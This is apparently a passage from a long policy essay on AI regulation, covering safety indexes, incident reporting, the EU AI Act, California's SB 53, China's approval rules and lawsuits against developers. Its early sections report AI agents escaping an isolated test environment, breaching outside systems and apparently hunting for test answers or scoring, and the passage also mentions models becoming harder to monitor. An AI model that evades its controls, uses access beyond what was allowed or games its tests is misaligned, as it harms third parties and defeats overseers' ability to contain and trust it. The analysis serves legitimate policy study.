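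The index relies heavily on its panel's judgement. The experts chose their own weights, and several of them, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, publicly support stronger regulation. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, which may partly explain their low marks. Mistral also objected that the method did not suit how it develops its models, which users can download and modify.

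Even a fair panel can miss a serious weakness. The panel gave OpenAI the best mark for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with various outside testers. Less than six weeks after the cutoff for evidence, OpenAI's models broke out of one of its own tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got past the controls, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face found that the agents were looking for the test answers and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR,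 which evaluates AI models, investigated separately and thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

According to its technical report, OpenAI established only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face, the victim, had already disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. A rule requiring developers to report incidents would not have helped during that week, because OpenAI had not yet noticed its agents' involvement. The rule would also have had to require developers to monitor their agents.

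OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to California. The state has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. OpenAI's lawyers and the state's could reasonably disagree about whether the attack fits.

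Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. The company had either failed to notice at the time or waited to say so, so the public found out up to three months late. Meta and Google also had breaches during tests in 2026, and another incident involved Australia's Medicare portal. These failures are hard to blame on one careless laboratory because they happened at several companies.

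### Eighty incidents and 27 disclosures

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

No court has tested this claim, and whether it holds depends largely on what counts as losing control. An agent that briefly left its test environment and reached nothing might belong on the longer list without deserving a public announcement. But minor cases can help a regulator, as near misses do in aviation, because a pattern among them can reveal a fault before anyone dies. A company that chooses which incidents to publish also decides whether outsiders can see such a pattern.

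OpenAI has publicly accepted that the Hugging Face attack was serious. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It also said that the attack had not affected customer data or its products. That can be true of OpenAI's own customers, even though the agents reached datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers. None of this explains the difference between 80 and 27, and the attorney general's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents.

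California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. If the complaint is accurate, investigators with legal powers learned about three times as many incidents as did people who relied on the company's voluntary disclosures. That is fairly strong evidence for compulsory reporting, but it comes from one party to a lawsuit.

### Pauses that nobody ordered

Companies have also limited releases and paused training without a government order. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations because the model could expose security weaknesses. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It stopped more work on its most capable models in September, when another agent got round its internet restrictions, and then shelved a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI also published a long account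 of the July attack, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own reports the same day.

These costly decisions are evidence against the view that AI companies will never put safety ahead of revenue. The companies also acted much faster than Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had. A developer can stop its own training run on the day it sees a problem, without proving anything to a court.

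However, OpenAI made its first pause after its agents had broken into another company. Members of Congress had introduced a bill in response to the attack, and California announced its investigation in September. Outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's restraint came from concern about safety and how much from fear of lawsuits and new laws. If fear played a large part, the pauses were partly an effect of legal oversight, or at least of the prospect of it.

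A company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but no one else had to agree that they were adequate. If a rival had released a better model in the meantime, OpenAI would have found it much harder to stay paused.

### The June order and the September accord

The federal government has so far tried to organise self-regulation rather than replace it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, it directs agencies to set up a scheme under which developers can let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives them. The order states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so a developer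 that expects an unfavourable result can decline to take part.

A company that can decline a voluntary test may still have its model blocked by the government. NDTV reports that by 12 June the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners on national-security grounds, and that it lifted the ban on 30 June. Developers might well prefer a statute that said in advance when the government could intervene.

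Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, wants to make government testing compulsory. He argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His point about clearances is persuasive for risks such as biological weapons, where a proper test may require classified knowledge.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP reports that the accord leaves room for future regulation but consists largely of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

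Wang and colleagues had recommended that any future promises be precise, suit the company making them, and let the public check whether the company has kept them. External auditors could partly meet the last recommendation, and would be an improvement on 2023, when nobody was responsible for checking. How much they help depends on who chooses and pays them, what they can inspect, and whether they publish their findings. An auditor who sees only finished models and written policies could miss an insecure test environment, as the experts who graded OpenAI did. Even if an auditor concludes that a model is unsafe, the accord gives nobody the authority to stop the company from releasing it.

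## What AI laws already in force have achieved

A statute, unlike the September accord, can require a company to answer a regulator's questions and punish it for refusing. The effect of AI laws on companies' behavior is harder to establish because most of these laws are very new. The best-measured one covers software that screens job applicants in New York City, a much simpler product than a frontier model.

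### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

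The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it recommends 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women for an interview, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.6, which is their rate divided by the men's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with it, though the employer may have broken other laws.

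For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer needs an audit only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, so the tool's score must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override the rest. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, and an outsider who finds no audit on a website can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

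The same discretion may distort the audits that employers do publish, nearly all of which reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.6 could also tell its recruiters to give the tool's scores less weight, conclude that the law no longer applied, and publish nothing. Applicants might benefit if the recruiters did rely on the scores less, but nobody outside the company would know.

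The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about a hiring tool, operators misdirected three quarters of the calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 possible cases among the same companies.

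After more than two years, it is fair to say that enforcement of this law has failed. Relying on complaints was a poor choice because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, especially if the employer has not told them. It is still unknown whether hiring became fairer. The city could have learned more by requiring every employer that uses such software to file a short declaration, with reasons for any claimed exemption. Inspectors would then have had a list of claims to check.

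### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *Article 53* requires providers to document how they trained and tested their models, and to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their limits. Providers must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

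*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places further duties on providers of the most capable models. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can demonstrate compliance by following the code, and otherwise must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The safety chapter sets deadlines for the reporting duty. For example, a signatory has five days to report a serious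 cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

Before the enforcement powers began, officials depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to a similar offer. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

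Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model under the European Commission's *Article 93*.

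#### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

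That second group is the closest we have to a measure of compliance with the EU's rules. The duty to publish a summary had applied for a year, though without penalties, and at least 30 companies had apparently taken no visible steps to comply. Some of them may not have had to yet, because the Act gives models that were already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027. Outsiders have the same difficulty as the students in New York in telling which companies had to comply, but the AI Office can ask each one.

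Companies probably have to answer the letters, despite their title. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems. But for general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 91* states that the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so.

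The AI Office has also opened channels for reporting violations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for insiders at model developers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Insiders can use theirs to alert the office to an incident that a developer has hidden. The public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so an ordinary user who suspects such an incident can't use that tool to report it.

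#### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The breaches of summer 2026 were the Commission's first hard case. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public found out. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. The reporting duty may have prompted the companies to come forward, although both were about to disclose the incidents anyway.

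The Commission sent the two companies questions in October and followed up in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

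It is legally unclear whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test, a problem that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before market release. Read literally, it would not cover the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach.

However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This reading makes better sense of the article, because a duty to assess the risks of development would be nearly useless if it began only once development was over. But the definition is fairly clear, and a company facing a fine of 3% of its revenue has a strong reason to challenge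 this reading in court. If the Commission loses, the EU would have to amend the Act to close the gap, because stricter enforcement won't do so.

Even where the Act clearly applies, the AI Office mostly relies on what companies tell it. Uuk reports that several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. The AI Office has had the legal power to evaluate models since August, but it is less certain whether it has the staff and equipment to evaluate a frontier model well.

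### The duties that the EU postponed

The AI Act also has detailed rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. They go much further than New York City's law, requiring companies to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Many of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the main group of high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

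The European Commission explained the delay by saying that member states had been slow to name enforcement authorities and that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Legislators had set the original dates in 2024 without knowing when the standards would be ready. Critics of early regulation who draw on Collingridge could fairly cite this as an example of a law that depended on knowledge legislators did not yet have. The delay also left the public without the rules' protection for at least sixteen months, and companies that had prepared on time gained little from doing so.

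The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission used its powers under a separate law on online platforms to write to Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps. A ban on a recognisable harm needs far less preparation than a duty to manage risk, because officials can identify a violation without a technical standard.

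### California's SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully and to hire outside auditors every year. It would also have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then convened a group of experts. According to the sponsor's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, their recommendations shaped SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

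California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow what they wrote. A framework must cover "catastrophic risk", which broadly means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority.

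In California, large developers that fail to make required reports, or to publish or follow their own frameworks, face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can seek these penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation. The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

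Large developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, published frameworks to comply with the law around the time it took effect. Most had already published similar policies voluntarily, so the law probably changed the content of their policies less than it changed the consequences of ignoring them.

An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of a company's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The attorney general has not publicly settled the question. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its pledge to pause,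 although it would have required an explanation, which Anthropic gave anyway.

California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 so far, and the Office of Emergency Services has published no incident reports. The lack of published reports does not indicate how many incidents occurred, because the law exempts individual reports from public-records requests and the office's first anonymized, aggregated annual summary is not due until 2027.

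That summary will need careful reading, because developers initially decide whether an event meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, or that companies' lawyers read the definition narrowly, as employers in New York City could with Local Law 144. California is better able than the city to find out which is true. Officials can question every large frontier developer because there are only a handful, and the attorney general has already used a subpoena to investigate OpenAI.

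Employees could also expose an incident that their company had misclassified. But in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while doing other work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell says lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill.

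Defenders of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as a law that relies on companies' expertise to manage risks and gives the government some means of checking their claims. Several contributors to that report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so they are knowledgeable but not detached. They, too, want better evaluation of models and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

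California's government has reached a similar view. On 18 November 2026, it recommended further legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). It proposed these standards less than a year after SB 53 took effect, which suggests that officials no longer think transparency is enough.

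### New York and Illinois follow

Two other states have copied much of California's approach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the California and New York laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

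The three laws complicate incident reporting for developers because each sets its own deadline and defines a reportable incident differently. A company whose model broke into another firm's systems might have 72 hours to report it in New York, five days under the EU's code and fifteen days in California. A company the size of OpenAI could handle this with one team, but the differences could still cause mistakes in the first days after an incident, when engineers are trying to contain it. Congress could replace the state deadlines with a single federal one, if it can agree on a law.

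### China's approval before launch

China's Interim Measures require both a security assessment and a government filing for any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a category that in practice includes most chatbots. A company can't open such a service to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has accepted the filing, so acceptance is effectively a licence.

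A Chinese technical standard issued in February 2024 sets targets for companies. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions, so that a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

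These rules have changed what companies do. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the regulator had approved it. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year, so the approval requirement slowed launches without preventing a large industry. An employee of one AI company said in a 2024 *Financial Times* report that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu have found that Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics far more often than American ones do.

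The regulator also pursues companies that skip the process. It said in June 2025 that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant apps and other AI products. This figure comes from the regulator itself, which has good reason to appear active.

China's experience shows that officials can test a general-purpose model against a fixed standard when they know what they want it to refuse, contrary to one objection to licensing. No comparable test exists for whether a model will escape its developer's control, and China's rules might not cover a model that escaped in a laboratory, because they exempt research. The Chinese system also confirms the fear that a government with power over AI models will use that power to control speech. An American regulator would have to respect the First Amendment, and a legislature could reduce the danger further by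 making approval depend only on specified physical and cybersecurity risks.

### Laws that are too new and laws that have failed

Whether officials have had the power and time to enforce a law matters more than how old the law is. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Law | Enforceable since | Enforcement so far | Evidence that conduct changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Two complaints; one violation found by the city among 32 companies | Very little: 18 of 391 employers had posted audits |
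| China's rules for generative AI | August 2023 | 302 services accepted by the end of 2024; campaigns against non-compliant products | Strong, mostly on political content and launch dates |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No known penalty | Published frameworks, though most developers already had similar policies |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2026 | Information requests to more than 30 companies; formal proceedings under consideration | Both developers told the Commission about breaches before disclosing them |
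| EU rules for high-risk uses | December 2027 at the earliest | None possible | None possible |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | None possible | None possible |

Local Law 144 is the only one of these laws whose enforcement has clearly failed, and its failure is a weak argument against regulating frontier AI. New York City had to find violations among thousands of employers, could impose only small fines, and had to use a definition that let employers exempt themselves. The EU and California oversee far fewer companies and can ask for documents that no outsider would see. The EU's high-risk rules have failed in a different way, because they did not take effect on their original start date. That delay should make legislators wary of any duty that depends on standards nobody has written.

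SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models are too new to judge, but some evidence should arrive soon. California's first summary will cover 2026, a year in which agents from at least two developers broke into other organisations. If the summary lists no critical safety incidents, the law's definition of such incidents is probably too narrow to be very useful. The European Commission could show that its powers work by establishing facts about the breaches beyond those OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered. If it closes the case relying on the companies' accounts, without examining a model or its test environment, the EU will have learned little more than it would have under a voluntary system.

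## Lawsuits for damages and for orders to stop AI development

The frontier AI laws in California and New York let the state seek penalties but give an injured person no right to damages. Someone who says an AI system harmed them must rely on tort law, most of which is older than computers. States and campaign groups are now using similarly old laws to ask judges to restrict the development of new models.

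### What an injured person has to prove

To win a negligence case, a claimant must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that its carelessness caused her a loss the law compensates. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost (B) is lower than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

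B < P × L

By this test, the developer in the trillion-dollar example would be careless to skip the precaution, which would cost $2 billion a year and prevent $10 billion of expected harm.

In a strict product liability case, the claimant must instead show that the product was defective when it left the company's control and that the defect injured her. A design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits. In a suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, the Florida Attorney General (2026) argues that ChatGPT fails both tests. He alleges that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to make unprompted suggestions about self-harm, and that OpenAI could have built one without the harmful features. He also counts human extinction among ChatGPT's risks, citing Altman's warnings. That argument is weak, because the risk-benefit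 test applies to the product on sale and the best-known warnings are about much more advanced AI.

Causation is often the hardest part to prove. The claimant must show that she would not have suffered the injury without the defect or the carelessness. In chatbot cases, a log of the whole conversation may provide unusually good evidence of what happened, but it can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. The link must also be close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. Courts have traditionally treated a suicide or a stranger's crime as breaking that link, with exceptions where the defendant should have foreseen it.

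Developers cannot predict exactly what a model will do, but this is only a partial defence because courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not its details. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The argument is reasonable, but it means that a developer that studies and publishes its risks gives plaintiffs more evidence than one that never looks for them. Aviation law reduces a similar problem by keeping the accident board's reports out of damages suits.

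### Whether a chatbot is a product

American courts have usually refused to apply strict product liability to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the contents of a book are not a product. Other courts had treated aviation charts as products, but the court distinguished those charts from books by comparing them to a compass. A chatbot gives advice in words, like a book, but like a product it also has design features that the company can change, such as a memory of past conversations.

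*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced an early ruling on whether a chatbot app is a product under liability law. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for her claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

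That line may be hard to draw in practice. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, his family can describe the fault as a missing safety feature, while the company can describe it as something harmful the chatbot said.

Judge Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The free-speech group FIRE urged her, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), to let an appeals court review that decision immediately. No appeals court had resolved the question by January 2026, when Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Judge Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, and she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as a judge must when a defendant asks for a case to be dismissed.

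### Raine and the Florida State University shooting

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging negligence and defective design (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They cite conversations in which they say ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI relies on the same conversations to deny that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

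The Raine case does not appear to have reached a verdict. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many similar suits are under way. The advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law had helped to file a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's courts before adding four more on 14 October 2026. The courts have combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding, which saves time and makes contradictory rulings less likely.

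The Florida State University suits are harder for the plaintiffs because the victims were not the ones using ChatGPT, and a crime came between its answers and their injuries. A gunman killed two people and wounded six on the campus in April 2025, and the accused man allegedly used the chatbot beforehand. In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the amended suits of survivors and victims' families, arguing that established law does not recognise their claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by the end of that month.

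OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool and "is not responsible for this terrible crime", as quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). That defence is plausible if the chatbot gave only information that the gunman could have found in a library. It would be weaker if the conversations contained clear signs of what he intended, and a plaintiff's case would be stronger still if the company had itself noticed the danger. Engadget also describes a report that in 2025 OpenAI flagged the account of the alleged attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not tell the police.

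### Four attempts to restrain development

Damages suits follow an injury, but since September 2026 plaintiffs have also asked American courts to restrict models that companies have not yet built. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, mostly over the dangers of ChatGPT to children and other users. On 28 September it asked for a temporary injunction that would apply before trial. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists six requests, including a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and a ban on developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. The state argues that OpenAI has in effect consented, saying that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Five days before the state's request, Altman had told the United Nations Security Council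 that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them.

The request to stop development does not fit the original complaint very well. Keeping minors off ChatGPT would address the harm to Florida's children directly. A ban on new models addresses a different danger, which arises in research facilities mostly outside Florida. It would also work like a licence without naming a licensing authority or a safety standard. A judge could sensibly grant the narrower requests and refuse the ban.

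On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They used the same outside lawyers and their filings share long identical passages, but each sued in its own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. They also raise complaints about children's data and about AI agents that break into other computers, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of such agents.

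The eight states want financial penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Nobody knows how to ensure that, so the order would effectively ban their development until the problem is solved.

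Four nonprofits went further on 12 November by suing five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the groups want to bar the companies from developing or releasing more capable systems, and to bar AI from independently conducting or directing research into such systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including pursuing superintelligence and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

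In California's narrower suit of 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing, missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. He wants a judge to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the unsafe ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

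| Plaintiff and defendant | Legal basis | Order sought on development | Defence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | No new models without independent safeguards and approval | Rules should cover the whole industry, not one company | Motion still pending in mid-November |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Mainly misleading claims about safety; also children's data | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure their alignment | ChatGPT has protections for children | Pending in eight state courts |
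| Four nonprofits against five developers | California's Unfair Competition Law, including public nuisance | No development or release of more capable systems | None filed by 13 November | Pending |
| California against OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Safer development and testing | Every major laboratory has the same problem | Pending |

The developers could also be sued for slowing down. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development. A company might therefore prefer a court order or a statute to a voluntary agreement with its rivals, because it could then defend itself more easily against such a claim.

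### Who may sue

A plaintiff needs standing, a sufficient stake in the dispute to bring the claim. Attorneys general rarely struggle to show this, because consumer-protection and nuisance laws authorise them to sue for the public. Nonprofits have to show more. Under a ballot measure that Californians passed in 2004, a private plaintiff can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

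The groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with threatened harms from the companies' models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California law is fairly favourable to this argument. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that the 200 to 250 hours of staff time a doctors' association had spent responding to an insurer's policy could be enough to let it sue. However, the organisation must have spent the resources responding to a threat to its existing mission, and the cost of preparing the lawsuit does not count.

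Some of the plaintiffs may meet this test more easily than others. Public Citizen works on medicines, energy and campaign finance, so it can plausibly say that AI took staff away from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI would find that harder to say, because its staff would presumably have been warning about AI anyway. All four groups would have more difficulty establishing standing in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing merely by spending money to oppose what a defendant does. The nonprofits sued in a state court, where that rule does not apply.

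Suing under the Unfair Competition Law helps the nonprofits with a second obstacle. A private plaintiff can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it suffers a special injury, different from everyone else's. The statute lets a plaintiff treat the violation of another law as an unfair practice, so the nonprofits can argue that they need to show only their own lost resources.

### Whether a danger can be a nuisance before it does harm

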